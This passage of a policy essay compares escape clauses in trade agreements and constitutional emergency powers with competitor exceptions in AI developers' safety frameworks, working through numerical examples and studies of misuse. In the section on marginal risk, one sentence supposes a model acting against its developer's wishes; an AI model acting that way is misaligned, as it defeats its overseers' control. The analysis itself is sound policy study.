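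Bagwell and Staiger (2005) study an escape clause limited by a waiting period instead of a payment. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that has used the escape clause to protect an industry must wait as long as the protection lasted before using it for that industry again. In their model, governments have private information about the political pressure they face, and no outsider enforces the agreement. They find that a waiting period can make the governments better off on average, because it gives each government a reason to save the exception for a worse time. But the worse time may come during the waiting period. If the developer used its exception for a minor attack on hospitals and a major one followed a week later, it would have to withhold its model.

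### An exception with proof

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, instead study a setting where one party makes a rule and another acts under it. The party that acts knows better than the rule-maker what the situation requires, but always wants to do more than it requires. A division manager, for example, knows which projects are worth funding but would also like a bigger budget. The rule-maker cannot use payments to correct this bias, but it can verify the other party's claim about the situation at a cost.

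Without verification, the best rule under fairly general conditions is a cap, and the party may do what it likes below it. With verification, the rule-maker can use what Halac and Yared call a "threshold with an escape clause":

- The party may choose any action up to a cap without asking.
- If its need exceeds a second, higher level, it may ask for verification. The rule-maker then learns the true need and allows exactly that much.

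The rule-maker punishes a party that asks for an exception when its need is below the second level. Many organisations have rules roughly like this. For example, some firms let sales staff offer discounts up to a certain percentage but require a supervisor's approval for anything larger. Beshkar and Bond (2016) study trade agreements in which a country sets its tariffs freely up to a ceiling but must justify exceeding it.

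For example, suppose criminals are attacking hospital networks, and the developer may supply its untested model to some of those networks. Between 0 and 1,000 networks need the model, every number is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true number. The developer always wants to supply 200 more networks than need it, because each network is a customer. The national cyber authority makes the rule. Measured in thousands of networks, the need is uniform on [0, 1] and the developer's bias is 0.2. The loss from supplying too many or too few networks is half the square of the error, so an error of 200 networks causes a loss of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

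With no rule, the developer always supplies 200 networks too many, and the loss is always 0.02. Suppose the authority sets a cap *c* and verifies nothing. A developer whose need is below *c* − 0.2 still oversupplies by 0.2, and all the others stop at the cap. The best cap equals the average need of those who stop there, so *c* = ((*c* − 0.2) + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 0.8, or 800 networks. In six cases out of ten, the need is below 600 networks and the loss is 0.02, which adds 0.012 to the expected loss. The other four cases add about 0.0027, so the expected loss is about 0.0147.

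Next, suppose the authority can verify the need at a cost of 0.005 per case, which it pays itself. If it verifies only needs above some level *v*, the best cap is the average need below that level, *v*/2. This cap is so low that even a developer with no real need would go up to it. When the need is exactly *v*, the cost of verifying must equal the loss from leaving the developer at the cap: ½(*v* − *v*/2)² = 0.005. This gives *v* = 0.2 and a cap of 0.1. The developer may supply 100 networks without asking, and may ask for more if over 200 need the model. The authority verifies eight cases in ten, at an expected cost of 0.004. Errors in the other two add about 0.0003, so the total is 0.0043, which is 70 per cent less than with the cap alone.

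The table applies the same formulas to other verification costs.

| Cost of verifying one case | Networks allowed without asking | Need above which the developer may ask | Share of cases verified | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 800 | – | 0% | 0.0147 |
| 0.001 | 45 | 89 | 91% | 0.0009 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 0.0043 |
| 0.010 | 141 | 283 | 72% | 0.0081 |
| 0.015 | 173 | 346 | 65% | 0.0115 |
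| 0.020 | 200 | 400 | 60% | 0.0147 |

The exception stops being worthwhile once verification costs 0.02 per case, which is also the loss from letting the developer have its way. If the developer's bias were twice as large, verification would be worth up to 0.08 per case, four times as much. Proof is therefore most valuable when the interests of the party asking for the exception are far from the public's.

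Verification also lets the authority make the ordinary rule much stricter. A cap without an exception has to be high enough for large attacks, and the developer uses the extra allowance in small ones too. Once the authority can deal with large attacks separately, it can lower the cap from 800 networks to 100. It has to check most cases in this example because an attack on 900 networks is as likely as one on 50. If large attacks were rare, it would have fewer claims to check.

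The gap between the cap and the second level excludes requests that aren't worth checking. A developer that truly needs 150 networks would like to ask for more than the cap of 100, but checking its claim costs more than the error does. If the authority cannot turn such requests away, it has to verify nine cases in ten. The loss then rises to 0.0047, and the exception stops being worthwhile at a verification cost of about 0.017. Halac and Yared suggest that a rule-maker with limited power to commit itself may want to make the other party bear some of the verification cost, to discourage such requests.

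According to Halac and Yared, verifying every case is never the best rule, because it's cheaper to give parties with little need a small free allowance. They also prove that a threshold with an escape clause is the best of all possible rules if verification is cheap enough and worth using at all. This result also appears in the published version (2020). In the example, the proof covers only costs below about 0.0013. At a cost of 0.005, the rule in the table is the best of its type, but another type of rule might be better.

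When verification costs are somewhat higher, a rule that verifies only middling claims can do better. The authority accepts the largest claims unchecked, but requires anyone who makes one to supply so many networks that a developer with a middling need would rather tell the truth. With a bias of 0.1, this rule can beat both a plain cap and a threshold with an escape clause when verification costs are between 0.005 and about 0.0067.

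Such a rule would be hard to follow. The authority would have to let some developers supply more networks than it had just found needed the model, or they would not ask for verification. It would also have to punish a developer that honestly reported a small need. Halac and Yared show that if the rule-maker cannot commit to such wasteful decisions, under mild conditions the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever verification is worth using. This is probably the more relevant result, because few public bodies could keep up such waste for long.

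### Price against proof

A price favours whoever gains most from using the exception, who may not have the best reason to use it. Suppose an early release during the attack is worth 3 to the developer and far more to the hospitals, while an early release just before a rival's launch is worth 12 to the developer and nothing to anyone else. If the exception costs 5, the developer will pay to beat its rival but not to help the hospitals. The price would still serve Rosendorff and Milner's purpose, since the promise would survive a strong temptation. Their model deals with how an agreement lasts and doesn't assess whether a particular use of the exception does any good.

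The trade record doesn't settle whether having to compensate or having to prove a case restrains governments more. As evidence that compensation matters, Rosendorff and Milner point out that countries used the GATT escape clause, which requires it, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping provision, which requires no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the United States, escape clause petitions never averaged more than eleven a year, while antidumping and anti-subsidy petitions peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. But Rosendorff and Milner also report that the escape clause had the highest standard of proof of any GATT safeguard. Governments may have avoided it because they could not prove their case.

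A reform in the 1990s provides a rough test of whether governments avoided the escape clause mainly because they had to compensate injured exporters or face retaliation. In the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, governments wanted countries to use the clause more and other forms of protection less, so they removed the exporters' right to retaliate during the first three years. If compensation and retaliation had been the main obstacle, use should have risen. *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown, 2002) describes a clause that remained unpopular even though its users now owed less compensation. This suggests that the main obstacle was something else, but the evidence is weak because antidumping duties still required no compensation, so a government that wanted to avoid it entirely still had a reason to prefer them.

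*The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) disputes an assumption behind the case for a price, that exceptions are safety valves for domestic pressure too strong to deter. In its account, trade policy results from bargaining between domestic groups, and the wording of an exception affects which groups join forces. An industry that wants protection often allies itself with environmental or public health campaigners, and both groups benefit. The pressure on a government is therefore partly a response to the exceptions available to it, whereas in Rosendorff and Milner's model the pressure arises independently of them.

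The same could happen with a testing promise with an exception for attacks on hospitals. The developer's sales department would have a reason to look for hospitals willing to ask for the new model, and some of them might need it. The authority would receive requests with both public and commercial motives. If it demanded proof of a purely public motive, it would have to reject nearly every request. It could much more easily demand proof of the attack.

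Some existing rules use both payment and proof. Until 2010, Halac and Yared report, the German government could exceed its borrowing limit in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then, the exception has required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control that has a major impact on public finances. Parliament must also approve the exception and a plan to repay the extra debt, so the government has to both prove an outside cause and pay for the exception. American retirement plans let savers do either. Those who withdraw money early usually pay a penalty, but can avoid it by documenting one of several listed circumstances.

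### What the models leave out

The calculations for the hospital example assume that the cyber authority always discovers the true need. In practice it might rely on the developer's own engineers, or want to keep the company's goodwill, and approve whatever the developer asks for. The developer would then supply 200 networks too many every time. The loss per case would be 0.02 from the excess networks plus 0.005 from the checks, or 0.025 in total, which is worse than having no rule. The exception in the example is still better than the plain cap as long as the chance of the authority being captured in this way is below one half.

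That margin exists only because no error in the example is very harmful. Suppose that supplying the model to more networks than need it also created a small chance of a disaster, with an expected loss of 10. The best rule without verification would then be a complete ban on early release, with an expected loss of about 0.17 from unprotected hospitals. If every early release required a request and the authority verified every claim, the expected loss would be 0.005 with an honest authority and about 10 with a captured one. This exception would be better than the ban only if the chance of capture were below about 1.6 per cent.

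Evidence can also be poor when nobody is dishonest, and courts often face this difficulty when deciding whether an emergency was real. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold roughly if verification is slightly unreliable. If it is very unreliable, verification only wastes money, so requiring proof amounts to charging a price for using the exception. In some earlier models, a rule-maker gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will respond to evidence. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that this result depends on the evidence being perfectly accurate. When evidence is imperfect, the cyber authority may therefore do better to decide beforehand what it will accept as proof of an attack than to decide while hospitals are asking for help.

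Putting a price on using the exception protects poorly against disasters. A price deters misuse because the parties will deal with each other again and want to keep cooperating. If a developer releases an untested model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, delaying its next model by three months would not undo the harm. And a developer that expects one release to decide its whole future has little reason to care about later cooperation, so a price will not deter it much.

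Both models also assume that the party facing the temptation does not write the rule alone. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments bargain over the price of using the exception. Rosendorff and Milner mention that a government that gives in easily to lobbies would prefer a lower price than one that doesn't, but their model avoids this conflict by making the two governments identical. An AI developer that writes its own safety framework has nobody to bargain with, so it can set the price so low that paying it is never a burden.

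Halac and Yared's model applies to a person who makes a rule for himself, such as a saver who wants to stop his later self from spending too much, but only if the later self can't change the rule. A pension plan holds the saver to his rule. A developer that can amend its own policy the night before a release lacks that protection, but could get it by writing the testing promise into its contracts with customers, who would then have to agree to any change.

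## The case for making AI safety promises depend on competitors

The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, both include commitments that depend on what competitors do. The developers argue that once a rival has gone ahead, keeping a safety promise may no longer protect anybody. Economists give a different reason for escape clauses in trade, which is that a promise needs a way to survive when keeping it becomes too expensive.

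### Why stopping alone might not help

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026) argues that the risk of a catastrophe depends on everyone who builds powerful AI systems. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the rest release systems with weak ones, the dangerous systems arrive anyway, and the least careful developers set the pace. The developer that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models, and governments have less reason to ask its advice. Anthropic concludes that the risk from the whole industry is what matters, and that it cannot promise to follow all its recommendations for the industry whether or not its competitors do.

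The argument assumes that competitors will continue whatever the careful developer does. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if every developer continues, 12 per cent if the careful one stops alone, and 4 per cent if the others stop too. If *q* is the probability that the others follow its example, stopping leaves an expected risk of 12 − 8*q* per cent, so the developer should stop if it puts *q* above 25 per cent. Nobody can estimate *q* well, and the developer has a financial incentive to underestimate it, because a low estimate justifies continuing.

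The 12 per cent figure also needs defending. It is higher than 10 per cent only if the careful developer's research and influence reduce the field's risk by more than the developer adds to it by pushing others to move faster. A company at the frontier probably has both effects.

### Marginal and absolute risk

This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose, rather than its absolute risk. In the running example, a rival has released an equally strong model without an outside test. If criminals can already get all the help they need from that model, the developer's untested model may add almost no danger, though its absolute risk is as high as before.

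The argument from marginal risk is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a rival's unguarded model creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If the only danger is that a particular group will use it to make a weapon, a second model offering the same help leaves the chance at 10 per cent, because the group already has what it needs. But if the danger is that a model will act against its developer's wishes, the second model can go wrong separately, and two independent 10 per cent chances give a combined chance of 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²).

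Even with misuse, two developers can each use the other's model to excuse their own. While both models are on the market, withdrawing only one would not reduce the risk, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Withdrawing both would remove the whole 10 per cent. Small risks also add up. If ten developers each create an independent risk of 2 per cent, none adds more than two percentage points, but the total risk is about 18 per cent.

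### Anthropic's clauses of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) originally made no exception in its safety commitments for dangerous rival models. Version 1.0 of its policy sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. A footnote allowed a model's level to fall if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' language models had become dangerous. Anthropic wrote that other language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The stated purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom.

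The same policy had one competitor exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI would also help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards fell far short of this. In such an emergency, the company "could envisage a substantial loosening" of its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible. The clause appeared under the procedure for updating the policy, so it was closer to a warning about a future amendment than to an exception ready for use.

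Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, version 2.0, set a much lower trigger. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add only a small extra risk, an argument the company had rejected thirteen months earlier. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government.

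The main text of version 2.0 was still strict. If Anthropic could neither meet the required standard nor find an equivalent stopgap, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which kind of safeguard was missing. It would also stop training comparable models until its security was good enough. Anthropic judged whether a model gave dangerous help with weapons by comparing it with what attackers could find online in 2023. A rival's later release could therefore change what Anthropic did about a dangerous model, but not whether the model counted as dangerous.

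### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI included a competitor exception in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework has two levels of dangerous capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open up new ones. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on four conditions:

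1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up this claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it, which is harder for outsiders to confirm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but only if the rival lacked comparable safeguards and OpenAI keeps stronger ones.

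The fourth condition is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The minimum level of protection therefore depends on the least careful developer. This makes the third condition the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

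Even without a formal adjustment, a rival's carelessness can also affect which safeguards OpenAI accepts. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new system's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The four conditions apply to changes in the level of safeguards OpenAI requires, not to this assessment. The group could therefore find weaker safeguards sufficient because of a rival's release, and OpenAI would not have to announce an exception.

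The competitor exception may change or disappear when OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the rewrite was under way because the company's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements, such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

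### Anthropic's version 3

With version 3.0, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans are not empty. For models that could help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, for example, it says it will maintain or improve its present protections. But it has accepted a duty to follow the more ambitious recommendations only in certain circumstances. Appendix A of the latest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, lists three scenarios:

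- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and must delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can.
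- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could introduce something similar at comparable or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but need not delay anything.

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In July 2026 it added that the second test requires actual acceleration, so the duties to delay do not begin if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

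These scenarios leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, Anthropic has no duty to delay a highly capable model, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

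Version 3 does regulate the use of marginal risk as a justification. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also set out any benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

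The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve it. Anthropic does not define "major role", so whether the extra approval is needed depends largely on how its executives describe their own reasoning.

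The board needs less consent to remove this safeguard than to satisfy it. It can change the policy after consulting the Trust, but it needs the Trust's agreement to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. A board that expected the Trust to refuse could delete the requirement for its agreement, although it would have to publish the change.

The table puts the four provisions that loosen a requirement, or justify going ahead, through the six questions that every exception clause answers.

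| Question | Anthropic's emergency clause (2023) | Anthropic's footnote (2024) | OpenAI's clause (2025) | Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | A developer at or near a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | A developer with a High or Critical system and no comparable safeguards | High industry-wide risk, to which Anthropic says it adds relatively little |
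| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Trust and governments | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, with advice from an internal panel | Executives, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| What it permits | "Substantial loosening" | Lower required safeguards | Lower safeguards, but above the rival's | Continued development or release |
| Time limit | None | None | None | None, but a new report every three to six months |
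| Cost to the user | A public explanation where possible | Admitting the overall risk and lobbying for regulation | A public acknowledgement and evidence of stronger safeguards | Four disclosures |
| Later review | No special review | Yearly outside review of procedure | No special review | Yearly outside review of procedure, and outside review of the report if the Trust requests it |

Neither company has set a penalty for using its escape clause of the kind Rosendorff and Milner describe, such as a fixed delay to its next model. Anthropic came closest in its 2024 footnote, where it promised to invest in lobbying but named no amount. A company that uses its clause mainly risks damage to its reputation.

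### Loosening and tightening

OpenAI's exception loosens a promise when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's first two scenarios tighten a weaker promise when rivals are careful or far behind. When everybody knows how careful the rivals are, "we will wait unless a rival is careless" and "we will wait if every rival is careful" require the same thing.

The two wordings lead to different results when a developer cannot tell how careful its rival was. Suppose the rival in the running example claims to have tested its model but publishes no results. The first wording requires the developer to wait, because it cannot confirm that the rival was careless, while the second allows a release, because the developer has no strong evidence that the rival was careful. Secrecy among rivals therefore keeps OpenAI's ordinary requirements in force but prevents Anthropic's second scenario from being triggered.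 Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

The tightening form lets a careful developer offer to match its rivals without risking being the only one to stop. It also gives a rival that wants the developer to slow down a reason to publish proof of its own safeguards. But every relevant competitor has to supply that proof, so a single secretive company can keep the second scenario from ever applying. Two developers with the same clause might also each wait for the other to go first.

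Other developers' policies take competitors into account in different ways. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that adoption of its measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a broad reservation with no procedure for invoking it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of the same month used the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. If a rival's model already gives the same help, a new one arguably enables nothing uniquely. The rival's release would then change whether Meta's model counts as dangerous, which Anthropic had ruled out for its own models in 2023. Meta would have no exception to announce, because the model would not meet the test.

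### The dispute over version 3.0

Some critics of version 3.0 had relied on the promise to pause, and Anthropic had encouraged them to take it seriously. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's response to the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of Anthropic's policy. The company had also promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

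The critics' best evidence is the 2023 footnote. An exception is easiest to defend when it covers something nobody foresaw, but Anthropic had foreseen that other companies might build dangerous models and had written that this would not excuse building its own. The change was in how much Anthropic might have to give up to keep its promise, which looks like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

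Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that the company would not help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. This is the collective action argument again. It is a serious argument, and it explains why Anthropic would want an exception for careless rivals. But the company already had one in the 2024 footnote, and it rewrote the promise even though, by its own account in version 3.0, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

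A better defence of the rewrite is that the old promise was becoming hard to apply. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that its newest model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Given the timing, Anthropic may have changed the rule because it demanded more certainty than tests could provide, or because it was closer to restricting the company. The report does not show which consideration mattered more.

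Anthropic can also reply that it never promised to keep the policy unchanged. From the first version, it had said it would revise the text, and it set out a procedure for doing so. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The reply answers the charge of breaking the rules, since the policy allowed amendments, but it is less satisfactory for people who had relied on the pause. If they should have understood that the company could withdraw that promise when competition became harder, they should assume the same about the three scenarios.

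Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has long argued that voluntary promises by AI companies cannot replace binding law. Anthropic's position is similar. In version 3.4 it writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. If such a body covered every developer, a company would have little reason to want a competitor exception. It would be harder to rule out an exception for a rival in a country that had not accepted the body's authority.

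## Are exceptions used beyond their purpose?

The competitor exceptions in AI safety frameworks are too new to have much of a record, but governments have used emergency clauses for centuries. If governments mostly use these clauses in real emergencies and stay within the limits, the case against writing exceptions is much weaker.

Researchers can't count misuse directly, because judging whether a government needed its emergency powers requires knowing what would have happened without them. Instead, they count things that are easier to observe, such as breaches of the constitution, deaths or arrests of journalists. All of these can also rise for reasons unrelated to misuse.

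### Emergencies that broke the constitution

The simplest test is whether a government obeyed its own emergency clause. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2021), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. They counted three kinds of breach: declaring an emergency unlawfully, ignoring the constitution's rules during it, and prolonging it beyond the permitted length. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies declared over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those declared over natural disasters.

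In the earlier numerical example, an exception was worth having as long as misuse made up less than 83 per cent of invocations. A rate of 13 per cent is far lower, but the comparison makes emergency clauses look better than they are, even setting aside that the example's losses were invented. A lawful emergency can still be misuse if the constitution requires only that the president believe an emergency exists, as in Fiji in 1990. Loose clauses should produce few violations because their conditions are easy to meet.

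Yet Bjørnskov and colleagues found the opposite in 97 emergencies that governments declared over domestic events. Unlawful emergencies were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one. Loose clauses may encourage governments to ignore the remaining limits. Or perhaps countries with overbearing executives tend to adopt loose clauses, in which case the clauses aren't the cause of the unlawful emergencies.

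During the pandemic, the difference between autocracies and democracies reversed. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. It also finds a higher risk of unlawful behaviour in countries with a better rule of law, which is odd if the measure captures only how badly governments behave. A plausible explanation is that democracies have stricter constitutional limits, which are easier to violate, and more independent courts to rule on violations.

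Serbia's government evaded a constitutional requirement that parliament confirm a state of emergency. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people four days before it declared the emergency. It then argued that parliament could not meet because of the ban, so parliament never confirmed the declaration.

### Deaths after natural disasters

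A more ambitious test is whether emergency powers do what their drafters wanted. If a government can requisition boats and enter private land during a flood, fewer people should drown. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, looked for this effect in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They used up to 1,511 observations, each covering one country in a year when it had a significant natural disaster.

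They scored the constitutions on an index of emergency powers, which has two halves:

- **Ease of declaring:** who may declare an emergency, who must consent, and how many grounds the constitution accepts.
- **Powers gained:** whether the executive may dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the press.

Each half runs from 0 to 1. Bjørnskov and Voigt then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected and for population, income, type of government and region, among other things.

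Bjørnskov and Voigt found no clear overall association between how easily a government could declare an emergency and the number of deaths in disasters. But greater emergency powers were associated with more deaths (coefficient 0.807, standard error 0.296). Because the analysis uses the logarithm of deaths, having all the listed powers rather than none corresponds to about 2.2 times as many expected deaths (*e*^0.807; 95 per cent confidence interval about 1.25 to 4). When they tested the powers separately, only the power to suspend rights had a clear association with deaths across all types of disaster.

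Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as a causal effect, but the evidence for that is weak. Constitutions rarely change, so the study mostly compares countries with one another. A country whose president may suspend rights and censor the press may also have corrupt building inspectors and poor ambulance services. Income and type of government capture only part of such differences. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that disaster-prone countries write more permissive clauses, which rules out one alternative explanation, but other differences between countries could still explain the result.

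The association was also no different in years when the government had declared an emergency. If misuse of emergency powers caused the extra deaths, those deaths should be concentrated in the years when governments had the powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt note that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, so they could have missed a real difference. They suggest that a constitution's wording affects how governments behave even without a declaration. But a general weakness in those states would explain the pattern at least as well.

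Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that most governments use emergency provisions for purposes other than saving lives. Part of their evidence is that spending and regulation rise more after large disasters where constitutions grant more emergency powers. They call the disasters pretexts, but rebuilding a flooded city also raises spending. They also write that governments with more emergency powers repress their citizens more after serious disasters, although the relevant estimates in their table are close to zero and not statistically significant.

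Bjørnskov and Voigt looked at two decades of disasters and found no sign that broad emergency powers saved lives, which weakens the case for granting them.

### The first wave of COVID-19

The pandemic allowed a cleaner comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. About half declared a state of emergency. Using daily data from up to 158 countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were much more likely to declare one if their constitutions offered them more power, and also more likely if they had more recorded infections. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments of all kinds behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their finding on infections contradicts the second claim.

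The first claim is doubtful too, because a well-meaning government would also be more likely to invoke an exception that gave it more power. Suppose the AI developer's exception for attacks on hospitals let it supply only one hospital. The developer would have little reason to invoke the exception, even during a severe attack. If it could supply a thousand, it would have both a well-meaning reason and a selfish reason to invoke the exception, and either would make invocation more frequent.

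How governments used their powers is therefore better evidence. Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded 132 events against journalists, such as arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Arresting a reporter does not stop a virus, so these events are a reasonable measure of misuse. They write in their abstract that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail media freedom. Some clearly did, but governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to do so than the others.

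One result does suggest that the clauses themselves contribute to abuse. Among autocracies whose constitutions grant extensive emergency powers, 52 per cent arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those whose constitutions grant few. Democracies showed no clear difference. However, autocrats who are inclined to arrest journalists may also be more likely to give themselves extensive powers.

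Some governments avoided the emergency clause. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and the Indian government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. The probability of a declaration was 79 per cent in democracies whose executives had weak decree powers, and between 41 and 60 per cent where those powers were strong, depending on what further powers an emergency would add. Autocracies showed no consistent pattern. Democratic governments thus seem to have used decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency, much as countries used antidumping law instead of the GATT escape clause. An unused clause may therefore be well drafted or just harder to use than the alternatives.

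### Democratic decline

Critics of emergency powers fear most that a temporary exception will end democracy, as it did in Weimar Germany. Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, tested this with data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They measured erosion with data from the Varieties of Democracy project, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent, which suggests that the estimate is sensitive to choices in the analysis.

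Both figures are relative. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75 per cent increase would bring it to 3.5 per cent. Most emergencies would still do no lasting damage of this kind, and some end quickly, as South Korea's did in December 2024.

In this research, misuse would mean using the emergency to weaken the institutions that limit the government. Lührmann and Rooney themselves discuss Turkey as an example in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). The 2016 coup attempt was a real emergency, but under the state of emergency that followed, President Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Measures on that scale went well beyond dealing with a failed coup.

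The statistics cannot show how often emergencies cause democratic decline, because crises make countries more likely both to declare emergencies and to become less democratic. Suppose that emergencies have no effect on democracy. In 1,000 years of democratic government, 200 are crisis years, with a 6 per cent chance of decline, and 800 are calm years, with a 2 per cent chance. Governments declare emergencies in 100 of the crisis years and 100 of the calm ones. On average, democracy would then decline in 4 per cent of the years with an emergency and 2.5 per cent of the years without one, even though emergencies caused none of the decline.

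| | Crisis years | Calm years | Declines | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 100 | 100 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4% |
| No emergency | 100 | 700 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 2.5% |

Because of the selection problem, a researcher who compared the two rows would find democracies 60 per cent more likely to decline under an emergency, even though the emergencies changed nothing. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for economic development, inequality and other factors, which helps to the extent that these reflect how severe a crisis is. But no standard dataset records how close a country came to civil war, or whether its president already intended to rule alone. They acknowledge this, and in the 2019 version they compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

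The effects of emergency clauses can't be inferred from the effects of emergencies alone, because governments without a clause declare emergencies too. Bjørnskov and Voigt cite their earlier finding that countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions are more likely to declare emergencies than countries with them. If the relationship is causal, a clause could reduce the number of emergencies even though each emergency is dangerous. But the same selection problem arises here, since the few countries without such provisions are unusual in other ways.

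### Suspending treaty rights

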